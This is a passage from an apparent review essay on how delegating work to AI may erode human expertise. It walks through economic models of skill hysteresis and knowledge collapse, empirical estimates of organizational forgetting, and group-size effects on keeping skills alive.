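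Battu's illustration uses *η* = 4, *ρ* = 1, *γ* = 2, *s*₀ = 0.85 and *α* = 0.60. Without AI, capacity settles at 0.95 if it starts above 0.05 and drifts towards zero if it starts below. More AI use raises this threshold and lowers the level at which capacity settles. The table gives both values, calculated from Battu's equations.

| Intensity of AI use | Exploration | Capacity needed to recover | Level at which it then settles |
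|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| above 0.58 | below 0.50 | no level is enough | falls towards zero |

The two levels meet at an AI intensity of about 0.58, and above that, capacity cannot sustain itself at any level. Suppose AI use rises to 1, stays there for a time, and then returns to zero. Capacity climbs back to 0.95 if it is still above 0.05. Otherwise it keeps falling even though AI use has stopped, an effect called hysteresis. People would then have to rebuild capacity directly, for example through apprenticeships, until it passed the 0.05 threshold.

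In this example, if people give up AI completely, they can return unless nearly all the capacity has gone. If they only cut their use to 0.4, they need four times as much surviving capacity to return.

The equation does not measure time in years, so how soon capacity falls to the threshold depends on the rate of decay. At full AI use, the fall from 0.95 to the threshold takes about 5.1 units of time. That is about 51 years if unpractised capacity decays at 10 percent a year, and about ten years at 50 percent. Battu describes the numbers as illustrative rather than calibrated, so neither figure is a forecast.

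The threshold disappears without increasing returns. With *γ* = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, capacity settles at 0.48 under full AI use and climbs back to 0.96 after the AI is removed, however little capacity remains at the start. Battu gives sensible reasons for a *γ* above 1, such as the need for mentors and a minimum of prior competence, but does not measure it. The hysteresis therefore depends on an assumption about how people learn, which would have to be tested separately for each trade.

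The damage also depends on the design of the AI system. A system that asks users for their own diagnosis before showing an answer, or gives them rival hypotheses to judge, may increase exploration, which makes *α* negative. With *α* = −0.20 and an AI intensity of 0.5, capacity settles at 0.99 and the threshold for recovery drops to about 0.01.

Ordinary performance figures may not reveal a decline in capacity, because the firm may still do its familiar work as well as ever. Battu models a firm's way of working as a valley, separated from the next by a barrier. The rate at which firms cross the barrier is roughly proportional to *e*^(−*b*/*z*), where *z* is capacity and *b* rises with the height of the barrier. If *b* is 1, halving capacity from 0.95 cuts the rate to about a third of its original value, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.10 cuts it to less than a seven-thousandth.

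These outcomes do not require competition. In a further illustration, Battu assumes that private users receive the whole immediate benefit of AI but only a small part of the future value of human capacity. With the paper's numbers, full AI use is best for users, but society does best at an intensity of about 0.47, which is below the point of collapse.

Battu proposes a test for such hysteresis. Researchers would bring randomly chosen teams to the same final level of AI use, some after a period of much heavier use, and then give them unfamiliar problems to solve unaided. If the results depended only on current AI use, the model would be unnecessary.

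### Who learns from whom

Battu's model assumes increasing returns partly because of mentors, but it does not represent them individually. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) makes them central. In its model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert who is in business hires several novices to do the routine tasks that machines cannot do, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert who hired them.

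Novices accept low pay to work with the best experts. But pay cannot fall below zero, and a beginner without savings cannot borrow to pay for training because a lender could not repossess the know-how. Novices can offer only their labour in exchange for training, and automating entry-level tasks reduces the best experts' need for it.

Suppose three senior underwriters have skill levels of 100, 80 and 60. The first two hire six novices each. The third is idle because novices cost more than this underwriter could earn from their work. The next generation has an average skill of 90, compared with 80 among the three seniors. Now machines take over a third of the novices' tasks, so each team needs only four novices. The four displaced novices join the third underwriter, who can now afford to operate. All twelve novices still have jobs, and output rises because three teams are at work instead of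 two. But the next generation's average skill is now 80, the same as the seniors' average, so skill no longer improves from one generation to the next.

Ide's model works the same way on a larger scale. Growth comes from the best experts passing their methods to many novices, and automation slows it by moving some novices to worse mentors, a change that a count of entry-level jobs would not show. Automation can also speed up growth if it saves the best experts so much supervision time that they can take on more business, since they may then train more novices than before. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits the displacement of novices better than this expansion by the best experts, but adds that direct evidence on where displaced novices go is scarce.

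The loss in this model is mild compared with losing the best experts' methods entirely. Those experts still train some successors, so their methods survive but spread more slowly. If the best experts later had reason to hire more novices, faster growth could resume, although output would start from a lower level than without the slowdown.

### Fewer beginners, and experts who train their replacements

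Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are concerned with the people who check what AI systems do. They argue that as AI makes it cheap to carry out tasks, the scarce resource becomes human ability to verify the results. That ability depends on experience *S*, which in their core model changes according to

*dS/dt* = *T*ₘ + *T*ₛ − *dS*

where *T*ₘ is the share of people's time spent on the routine work that AI can take over, *T*ₛ is the share spent practising on simulated cases, and *d* is the rate at which experience decays. AI reduces *T*ₘ, and with it the practice that turns beginners into experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop".

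Experience settles at (*T*ₘ + *T*ₛ)/*d*. If *d* is 0.05 a year and people spend 60 percent of their time on routine work and none on simulation, it settles at 12. If AI cuts routine work to 10 percent, experience falls towards 2, reaching 5.7 after twenty years. The cost of checking a task is inversely proportional to experience, so it has roughly doubled by then. An insurer that could afford to check judgements whose results take ten years to appear can then afford to check only those whose results appear within about five.

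If routine work then returns to 60 percent, experience recovers to 90 percent of its old level after about 33 years. The model has only one steady state for each amount of practice, so experience always recovers eventually when practice does. This is a slow return with no hysteresis under the grades of irreversibility set out earlier.

This is because an hour of practice in this equation adds the same amount of experience whether experts are plentiful or nearly gone. Yet Catalini and colleagues also write that juniors learn by working beside experts and seeing which facts the experts ignore. If so, practice should become less productive as experts disappear, and a model that included this effect would be closer to Battu's, perhaps with a similar threshold. The two papers therefore reach different conclusions about reversal largely because only Battu's model includes the contribution of existing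 skill to new learning.

Experts also contribute to their own replacement. When an underwriter corrects an AI system's quote, the system can learn from the correction. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". In their model, the knowledge available to AI grows in proportion to the time experts spend steering and verifying. An expert gains little by refusing this work, because someone else with similar experience will take the fee. As experts correct AI on more of the unusual cases, fewer cases remain that only experts can handle.

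### Could AI teach people what it has learned from them?

This transfer of expertise suggests an objection to the worry about lost skill. If AI systems absorb what underwriters know, the knowledge still exists after the last underwriter retires, and people might relearn it from the machine. Catalini and colleagues partly support this objection. They expect AI to create realistic practice cases tailored to each learner, which they say could be far more efficient than traditional education. Whether people learn well from AI is a question for experiments.

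An AI system could teach a skill this way only if it had first learned the skill itself. A correction records the price an underwriter chose, but not necessarily the signs in a survey report that prompted it, so a system could learn to predict an expert's prices without being able to show a beginner what to look for. It would probably learn even less about the routines that a team carries out together.

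How much of the underwriters' skill AI preserves also depends on how the human-run firms disappeared. Firms that switched to AI by choice will often have had their underwriters correct it for a few years, and may own the record of those corrections. A firm that refused to use AI until it closed leaves no such record. The surviving AI-run firms may use systems trained on old claims data, without any observations of an underwriter at work. AI would then preserve the least skill where human underwriting ended because firms closed rather than because they chose to switch.

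Simulated practice also takes up learners' time. With the numbers used above, and routine work at 10 percent of people's time, keeping experience at its original level of 12 would take another 50 percent of their time in simulated practice. Catalini and colleagues' fuller equation includes the fidelity of the simulation. If an hour of it taught half as much as an hour of real work, the requirement would double to 100 percent, which is more time than people have left after routine work. Simulated practice also earns no premiums, so somebody must pay for it, whereas apprentices' work used to cover part of the cost of supporting them.

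Independence is probably the hardest requirement to meet. In the insurance example, firms wanted their underwriters back because the AI systems misjudged rare disasters. People who learned underwriting from those systems might learn the mistake too. Catalini and colleagues similarly point out that when one AI system checks another, errors the two share go unnoticed. To avoid passing errors on, teachers would need some other source of truth, such as the original loss records or an archived system from when underwriters were still correcting it.

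The objection weakens any claim that lost skill can never return. In Battu's example without AI, people need only 5 percent of full capacity for recovery to begin, and a good teaching system might get a small group that far. The objection seems strongest for skills whose results people can test quickly, because learners can then find the machine's mistakes themselves. It is weaker for judging rare disasters, where a mistake may take decades to show.

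### Knowledge that a whole community shares

Experts rely partly on knowledge from other people's work. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how ship engines fail, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one tanker's engine. A good decision needs both. People investigate a case for their own benefit, but in doing so they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. When AI advises them on the case, they don't have to investigate it, so that addition to shared knowledge is lost.

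General knowledge also goes out of date, as ships and engines change. Acemoglu and colleagues measure its stock by its precision *X*, which from one generation to the next follows

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *N*) + *Σ*²

where *N* is the new information that people produce and *Σ*² measures how much the world changes. If *Σ*² is 0.1, a community with a stock of 5 must produce new information worth another 5 in each generation to stay level. If it produces none, the stock falls to 3.3.

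A smaller stock of general knowledge is easier to maintain. Once the stock is very small, halving it cuts the new information needed to maintain it to about a quarter. But people also make less effort as general knowledge shrinks, because understanding a particular case is less useful to someone who lacks the general background. Knowledge collapses if the effort people make falls faster than the effort required.

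The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1 percent. When the stock of knowledge is very small, halving it cuts effort to a half if the elasticity is 2, to a quarter if it is 4, and to an eighth if it is 6. Below an elasticity of 4, people still put in more than enough effort to maintain a very small stock, so it grows back. AI then lowers the level at which knowledge settles but does not drive it to zero. Above 4, knowledge declines towards zero once it falls below a threshold, and more accurate AI raises that threshold. Beyond a critical accuracy, knowledge collapses whatever its starting level.

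An elasticity above 4 is a hard condition to meet in a profession with compulsory training. Acemoglu and colleagues note that minimum years of medical training make doctors' effort less elastic. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, also stresses that the collapse is conditional, and sees better pooling of validated human knowledge as the remedy. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, too, better sharing raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. If AI also produced new general knowledge without human effort, some general knowledge would remain even after a collapse.

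In this model, society gains from moderately accurate AI and loses from very accurate AI. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. When effort is elastic enough for a trap, that fraction is between 80 and 100 percent. A regulator aiming for the best outcome would therefore set accuracy fairly close to the collapse level, with little room for error in measuring either level.

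The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, describes a two-phase policy. A temporary moratorium on AI agents would let people rebuild general knowledge above the threshold, and a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy would follow. The moratorium lowers the threshold but does not remove it, so it would have to begin before knowledge fell below the threshold that applies without AI. Otherwise, knowledge would keep declining through the moratorium, as capacity does in Battu's example.

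Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model uses identical cohorts that do not overlap, and that including overlap would change its results on stability. The objection is plausible because knowledge in the model passes from one cohort to the next only through the shared stock, so a retired underwriter cannot teach a beginner who would otherwise have given up. Older people who kept teaching could slow a collapse, or perhaps prevent one, although they might also hide the collapse until they died.

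### Lock-in among users who stop checking

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, asks why people would keep delegating if the collective result was bad. Each user can check AI output carefully or accept it with little checking. Hila treats this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which accepting is better for each user whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if everyone checked.

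The benefit to a user of delegating, when *n* others do the same, is

*U* = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they cost, and *r* is the advantage of working in the same way as other people. Hila assumes that quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Suppose that *C* is 2 and *r* is 0.05. With 20 users and a quality of 8, each gets a benefit of 5. With 100 users and a quality of only 4, each gets 7. Delegation has become more attractive while its results have become half as good, because the advantage of following the majority outweighs the decline.

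This is a reason why nobody would return alone, much as no single insurer would in the industry where all twenty firms switched. Hila adds that a persistent minority of users who care about understanding or accuracy may keep the group from converging fully on delegation, and that institutions can change the incentives through audits and disclosure rules. But the equation has no separate variable for users' level of skill, so it cannot be used to predict whether their ability to evaluate results would come back at once, slowly or never if everyone stopped delegating.

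### What happens when firms close

None of the five models has human-run firms that compete with AI-run firms and go out of business. Battu explicitly leaves out strategic firms. The decision-makers are individuals in knowledge-sharing communities in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, and individual users in Hila's. Catalini and colleagues want policy to keep reckless deployment from outcompeting safe deployment, but their core equations track a single stock of experience for the whole economy. The earlier model of Besanko and colleagues has competing firms that lose know-how, but no beginners who need training.

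Ide's model comes closest to linking the closure of firms with the loss of skill. Experts who cannot make a profit take no novices, so their knowledge disappears with their generation. But these are the least skilled experts, and better automation brings some of them back into business. In the argument about AI and competition, by contrast, automation closes firms whose skills might be valuable later. Ide ranks all expertise on a single scale, so the model cannot represent an underwriter who is expensive in calm years but indispensable in turbulent ones.

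*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) gives a verbal account that connects competitive pressure to lost skill more directly. It describes managers who see plausible AI output and conclude that AI has replaced the underlying human capability. They hire fewer people, and apprenticeships and tacit knowledge decline unnoticed. Competition and financial markets encourage this by rewarding quick savings. But the firms that lose the skill stay in business, so the loss comes from their own choice to delegate.

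A hypothetical example can illustrate what a combined model would add. It uses Battu's equation with *γ* = 2, with unpractised skill decaying at 10 percent a year and the other parameters kept in proportion. Exploration across the ship insurance industry equals 0.85 times the human-run firms' share of the market. In the example, two industries have each lost half their capacity when conditions turn in favour of human underwriters.

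In the industry that delegated by choice, all the firms switch back together. Exploration returns to 0.85 immediately, and capacity rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in about twelve years. In the other industry, closures have reduced human-run firms to 1 percent of the market. Even with a growth advantage of 0.10 a year, they would take the 46 years calculated earlier to reach half the market, with little practice in the meantime. By then capacity has fallen to about 0.01, below the 0.05 needed for recovery. The delay caused by selection has made a recoverable loss self-sustaining, even though human-run firms never disappeared and conditions favoured them throughout.

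This result depends on the assumption that the whole industry shares a single stock of skill. If the surviving firms can train successors on their own, their underwriters may be as skilled as before, and only a shortage of underwriters limits the recovery. But if the firms rely on shared training schemes, surveyors and a supply of recruits who expect the trade to last, their skill can decline along with the rest of the industry's.

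## Statistical estimates of forgetting and of what survives a firm's closure

The models above assume a rate of forgetting, and the examples used invented rates. Since 1990, researchers have tried to estimate actual rates from the production records of shipyards, restaurants and factories.

### Inferring forgetting from costs

In the conventional learning curve described earlier, a ship launched five years ago counts for as much as one launched last month, which leaves no room for forgetting. To allow for it, researchers replace total output with a stock of experience *K*, which from one month to the next follows

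*K*′ = *λK* + *q*

where *q* is the month's output and *λ* is the share of old experience that the firm retains. If *λ* is 1, *K* is simply total output, as in the conventional curve.

Nobody can observe *K*, so researchers infer *λ* from unit costs after output has slowed. Suppose two shipyards have each built 60 ships at the same pace, and each doubling of experience cuts the cost of a ship by 20 percent. One yard starts its next ship immediately. The other stands idle for six months first, and its next ship costs 25 percent more. That difference corresponds to half the experience, so the idle yard's stock halved in six months, a retention rate of about 89 percent a month. Real yards seldom stop completely, so researchers find the value of *λ* that best fits the records of all the yards in all the months.

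Monthly losses compound, so the share left after an idle year is *λ*¹². The table uses the same 20 percent learning rate.

| Experience lost each month | Experience left after an idle year | Cost of the next unit, if it was 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3 percent | 304 |
| 15 percent | 14 percent | 187 |
| 6 percent | 48 percent | 127 |
| 4 percent | 61 percent | 117 |
| 3 percent | 69 percent | 112 |

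### Shipyards, pizza stores and an airliner

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, applied this method to American yards that built the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. More than a dozen yards built the same design but started at different times, which made them easy to compare. The study related each yard's monthly output to its labour, building berths and stock of experience. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes the physicist César Hidalgo, whose 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet* puts the study's estimate at a loss of 15 to 25 percent a month. These two rates are the first two rows of the table. At the higher rate, a yard that stood idle for a year would lose almost all its experience.

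Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, found even faster losses in fast food. They collected weekly data for a year and a half from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, all in one chain but owned by ten different franchisees. The cost of a pizza fell significantly as a store gained experience, but that experience faded by about 17 percent a week, or about half in a month. By that estimate, a store that closed for a year would lose practically all the efficiency it had gained through practice, though its staff could presumably still make a pizza. The method measures only the loss of that efficiency, not whether a producer can still make the product.

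Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of 250 L-1011 TriStars, which were wide-body airliners. The labour needed for each plane fell at first, as a learning curve predicts, but rose again when orders dried up in the 1970s and Lockheed cut production. A conventional learning curve cannot reproduce that rise, because it depends on cumulative output, which never falls. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4 percent of its experience a month, or 39 percent a year.

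The equation also implies how quickly a producer would recover. A yard that builds ten ships a month and forgets 25 percent of its experience a month can accumulate at most 40 ships' worth, because at that level it loses as much each month as it gains. After an idle year, it would be back to 90 percent of that level within eight months. At Lockheed's rate of 4 percent, an idle year does less damage, but getting back to 90 percent takes nearly three years. Producers that forget quickly also relearn quickly, since only recent experience counts for much. The equation closely resembles the one Catalini and colleagues use for experts' experience, and neither has a threshold below which recovery fails. If it held for human underwriting, the skill would recover slowly after a long break.

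The studies could not test that implication, because the yards, stores and factory they observed were still operating. The figures for an idle year are extrapolations from periods of lower output. The evidence on complete stops comes from case histories, such as that of Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads.

### What can pass for forgetting

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated forgetting in the shipyards using data he constructed from primary sources at the US National Archives. His rates are much smaller than the earlier ones, and he concludes that they "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's rates at 3 to 6 percent a month and infers that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 percent, but at 3 percent the yard would still have more than two thirds of its knowledge after a year.

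One reason for the difference is that Thompson could control for the mix of ships each yard was building. Several yards moved from Liberty ships to other vessels later in the war. Suppose a yard moves a fifth of its workers to a new type of ship that will take months to finish. If output per hour is calculated from everyone's hours but only the completed Liberty ships, it appears to fall by a fifth, although nobody has forgotten anything. A researcher who doesn't know about the new ships will attribute the fall to forgetting.

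Estimates of forgetting also depend on the assumed shape of the learning curve, and Thompson tried several alternatives. In the equation above, experience levels off when output is steady, so costs level off too. But costs would also level off if workers had learned nearly all there was to learn about building a Liberty ship. An analyst who assumes that learning never runs out could mistake this plateau for a balance between learning and forgetting.

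Argote, Beckman and Epple found that hiring and departures did not contribute significantly to changes in the yards' productivity, although staff turnover is the most obvious cause of real forgetting. The yards' routines may have decayed while most of the people stayed, or something other than forgetting may have raised costs. Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, names departing staff, lost records, decaying social networks and obsolete technologies as causes. A single depreciation rate combines all of these, although they have different consequences for a return to human work. A firm that wants its human underwriters back has to replace the people who left, but it does not need their skill with a computer system that nobody runs any more.

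Shortages of parts can produce the same pattern in aircraft factories. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, re-examined Lockheed's L-1011 alongside the MD-80, a smaller airliner built by McDonnell Douglas. Two of the three had worked on cost analysis at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. As Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they first looked at strikes, during which supervisors and managers replaced production workers on the line. At both companies, costs rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. Kleiner and colleagues attribute the rise to individual workers getting out of practice and find no sign of organizational forgetting.

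They then modelled production costs with variables for strikes, parts shortages and airliners grounded for maintenance. Grounded planes matter because an airline may demand that the factory send it a part from an unfinished plane. The model closely tracked the actual costs of the MD-80, including a costly period when output was rising to meet new orders. Forgetting would raise costs at such a time, because the factory has just come out of a slow period, but so would suppliers who cannot keep up.

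The result for the L-1011 is weaker because Lockheed's data on parts shortages were unavailable and the researchers used a proxy. The strikes also provide little evidence about long breaks, because the same workers come back after a strike and the managers in these factories had kept practising in the meantime. When an insurer delegates underwriting to AI, its underwriters and their managers both stop practising, possibly for decades.

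There is some doubt even about the learning that these studies assume, because unit costs can fall as output accumulates for other reasons, such as better equipment. A shipyard that became more efficient by buying cranes would keep that gain for as long as it kept the cranes. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright, whose 1936 paper on airframes is the classic source for the pattern, was careful not to call it a learning curve.

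### Later estimates, and what they imply over ten years

*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* reports moderate rates of forgetting among 295 of a car manufacturer's suppliers, which had carried out 2,732 projects to improve quality. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16 percent of the quality gains from ordinary experience and 13 percent of those from the projects. These rates are far lower than the original shipyard estimates, but the figures are not strictly comparable because these concern defects rather than costs.

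*Learning by Doing in a Multiproduct Manufacturing Environment*, by Egelman, Epple and colleagues, found no evidence that knowledge depreciated at a leading maker of high-technology components. The study used ten years of weekly data, along with surveys and long observation of the factory. It accounted for the productivity lost when a production line had to handle very different products, or more variations for particular buyers. Argote and Epple, whose shipyard estimates had shown rapid forgetting, were both on the team. Because the factory was in continuous production, the study shows only that an active firm can retain what it knows, as Nelson and Winter's account of routines would predict.

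The estimates run from zero to 17 percent a week. Some of this spread is probably real, since a pizza store with high staff turnover has fewer ways to retain knowledge than a factory full of engineers and specialised machines. The better-controlled studies tend to find less forgetting, which suggests the early figures were too high. A rate near zero would make the dominance in Besanko and colleagues' model less likely.

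Delegation to AI could last much longer than a slump in aircraft orders, and over a decade the differences between the positive monthly rates hardly matter. At a loss of 3 percent a month, less than 3 percent of the original experience remains after ten years, and at 25 percent a month effectively none does. The car suppliers' annual rates would leave about a sixth to a quarter, and a rate of zero would leave all of it. Whether unused know-how fades at all therefore matters most for a late return to human work. The shipyard data do not settle this, since they are compatible with rates of zero and of several percent a month.

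No study justifies applying a constant rate of forgetting for ten years. Forgetting may slow once the least durable knowledge has gone, leaving a core that people keep for life. But a firm with no measurable forgetting today would still lose its underwriters to retirement if it trained no successors.

### What happens to know-how when a firm closes

All these estimates concern firms that stayed in business. Other researchers have traced what happens to a closed firm's documents and to people who move from one firm to another.

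Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, used patents to track documented knowledge in the disk-drive industry, where many innovative firms failed. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so citations give a rough record of which firms used whose inventions. They found that when a disk-drive maker left the industry, other firms used its inventions less but did not stop using them. To explain the drop, they draw on Nelson and Winter's idea of a template, a working original that is lost when a firm closes, even though rivals can still read its patents.

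This is good evidence that a firm's inventions survive its closure, but weaker evidence about the rest of what the firm knew, because patents leave out tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's sense of why a batch of drives keeps failing. Underwriters produce very few patents, so a closed insurer would leave less for others to read.

Other research on disk drives shows that know-how moves with people. Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge Transfer through Inheritance*, found that firms founded by former employees of disk-drive makers survived better than other new entrants, and that what the parent company knew influenced what the new firm could do. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, found a similar pattern among Silicon Valley law firms over fifty years. What a departing lawyer brought to a new firm improved its chances of survival,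 while the old firm's chances got worse. The effect depended on how senior the founder had been. A senior partner has seen how the firm recruits, prices its work and settles disputes, and can set up the same arrangements elsewhere.

Some of a person's skill does not transfer between organizations. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. Surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently performed there, but operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that star stock analysts performed worse after changing employers, especially if they moved without their teams.

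These results favour Levitt and March's view that part of a capability belongs to the group. If a routine were only the skills of the people who perform it, a surgeon would be equally good in any operating theatre of the same quality, and an analyst would lose little by leaving colleagues behind. An investor who wanted to revive one of the closed ship insurers would therefore do better to hire a whole team soon after the closure than to hire the same number of underwriters from different firms years later.

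Ownership can also limit how far know-how spreads. In the study of pizza stores, experience at one store helped other stores with the same owner, but not stores owned by other franchisees of the same chain. The wartime shipyards that opened late started out more productive than the early yards had, so some knowledge had reached them. Once a yard was running, however, it gained nothing measurable from the experience of other yards.

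### When no similar firm is left

In the disk-drive and law-firm studies, other firms were doing the same kind of work. Departing engineers could find jobs as engineers, and the people who read a failed company's patents designed disk drives themselves. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) called a firm's ability to recognise, absorb and apply outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. A disk-drive maker has plenty of this capacity for disk-drive technology, but an AI-run insurer that employs no underwriters would have very little for understanding a closed competitor's files.

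In the imaginary ship insurance industry, twelve human-run firms close one after another. The first firm's know-how has a good chance of surviving, because its thirty underwriters can apply to eleven similar firms, and those firms can copy whatever it did well. When the twelfth firm closes, its underwriters have no similar firm to join, so they stop practising their trade. A table of business failures would not show this difference.

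Citation studies cannot show what happens after the last firm of a type closes, because researchers detect the survival of a failed firm's knowledge by observing other firms that use it. Hoetker and Agarwal's results therefore support re-creation where some firms of the same type survive, but provide little evidence about a type that has died out.

The disk-drive industry was also growing fast while many of its firms failed, so the survivors had reason to hire. Human-run insurers losing customers to AI would be cutting staff just as underwriters from failed rivals were looking for work. Even the early closures could therefore lead to more lost know-how than the disk-drive evidence suggests.

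A working example in another country can sometimes fill the gap, as in the case of Samuel Slater, which kingcnut retells from Hidalgo. In the late eighteenth century, Moses Brown of New England acquired a spinning machine built by two Scotsmen who had seen Richard Arkwright's British system. The machine was faulty, and its builders did not know how to operate it. Brown had the equipment, but he could not begin proper production until Slater, who had worked with such machines in Britain, where the trade was still active, arrived and repaired it. The skill then spread slowly through New England as people taught one another.

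## Experiments on skill loss in small groups and among AI users

A group can lose skill at a craft it still practises if too few people are learning from one another. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled this for crafts such as making nets or bone tools. In the model, each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most learners end up less skilled than the expert, because they see what the expert does but have to guess at much of the reasoning. A few surpass the expert through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

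From one generation to the next, the group's average skill *z* changes by

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* is the usual loss in copying, and *β* measures how much the copies vary. More learners help because the best of many varied copies is likely to be better than the best of a few. But each doubling of *N* adds only the same fixed amount.

The number of learners needed to keep skill steady is *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577), so the ratio *α*/*β* measures how hard a skill is to maintain. A skill with a ratio of 5 needs about 83 learners, one with a ratio of 7 needs about 620, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. With exactly the required number, each generation has about a 43 percent chance of producing someone more skilled than the previous best.

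In the imaginary ship insurance industry, the twelve human-run firms employed 360 underwriters. If all of them could learn from the best of the 360, they could maintain skills with a ratio of up to about 6.5. A single surviving firm with thirty underwriters could maintain skills only up to a ratio of about 4. Skill in the harder parts of underwriting would decline there over successive generations of staff, even though the firm would still be a working example of the human-run alternative.

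Unlike Battu's model of adaptive capacity, this one has no skill level below which recovery fails, because the change in skill depends on the number of learners, not on how much skill is left. Recovery can still be very slow. With a ratio of 8.5, a group of 4,000 gains 0.37*β* per generation and a group of 1,000 loses 1.02*β*. A group that spent ten generations at the smaller size would need 27 at the larger size to make up the loss.

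### Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Earlier Tasmanians had also had a wider range of tools. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from sites all over the island at around the same time, while simple stone tools slightly improved.

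Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners, enough by the formula to sustain skills with a ratio of up to 7.3. The model therefore predicts that an isolated population of this size would lose its most complex techniques and keep the simple ones, as the Tasmanians apparently did. It could also explain why bone tools never came back. An inventive person might have made one again, but with so few learners the copies would have deteriorated until the craft died out a second time. By the same reasoning, a founder who re-created human underwriting would need both a good team and enough successors to keep it going.

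Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians had good reasons to give up some of these things. For example, seals and seabirds may have been a better source of food than fish. Henrich responds that the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar climate farther south, used nets, bows, barbed spears and sewn canoes. These foragers were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. Some researchers doubt that the Tasmanians ever fished, since the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

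Lost skills can sometimes be recovered. On the largest of the Banks Islands in the Pacific, people were gradually relearning how to build canoes by the mid-nineteenth century, although the new canoes were cruder than the old ones.

The Tasmanian case is relevant because firm closures, like rising seas, can reduce the number of people who learn from one another. It offers little evidence about selection among firms, because competition did not eliminate Tasmanian toolmakers.

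### Tests in the laboratory

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes an experiment in which Derex and colleagues (2013) put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a short video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew their own in a computer game that scored each tool by how much food it would catch. After each of 15 rounds, the students saw their teammates' designs and scores. Most students' first tools were worse than the video's. The final designs from groups of 8 and 16 were as good as the video's or better, and the two sizes did about equally well.

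The net was the more complex tool, and small groups were more likely to abandon it. There were about a dozen groups of each size. By the last round, nobody was drawing nets in eight of the pairs, five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one of the groups of sixteen.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed these data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. A group of sixteen has sixteen chances to include somebody who draws nets, so it could keep the net even if each of its members were less able to draw one than a member of a pair.

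In *Derex et al. reply* (Derex 2014), the original team estimated that a lone player would have an 80 percent chance of drawing only arrowheads in the last round. If players chose independently, nets would disappear from 64 percent of pairs but only 3 percent of groups of sixteen, and the actual counts were consistent with this. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to draw nets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

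The experiment supports the fairly modest claim that larger groups keep a difficult skill because they contain more people who might be practising it. Derex expects this to be the main way group size matters. If so, a trade that survives in two or three small firms could lose a method when the few people who use it happen to stop.

In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people work on jigsaw puzzles in chains, with each generation starting from the unfinished puzzles of the one before. Later generations placed more pieces than earlier ones when people could see three earlier attempts, but not when they could see only one.

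Derex and Mesoudi review this research in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*. They count five experiments from four research groups that support an effect of group size, and cite two others as exceptions. They warn that most of the experiments let people combine ideas from several demonstrators, whereas learners in Henrich's model copy only one. Some of the benefit of larger groups in the laboratory may therefore come from a process the model leaves out.

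### The dispute over population size

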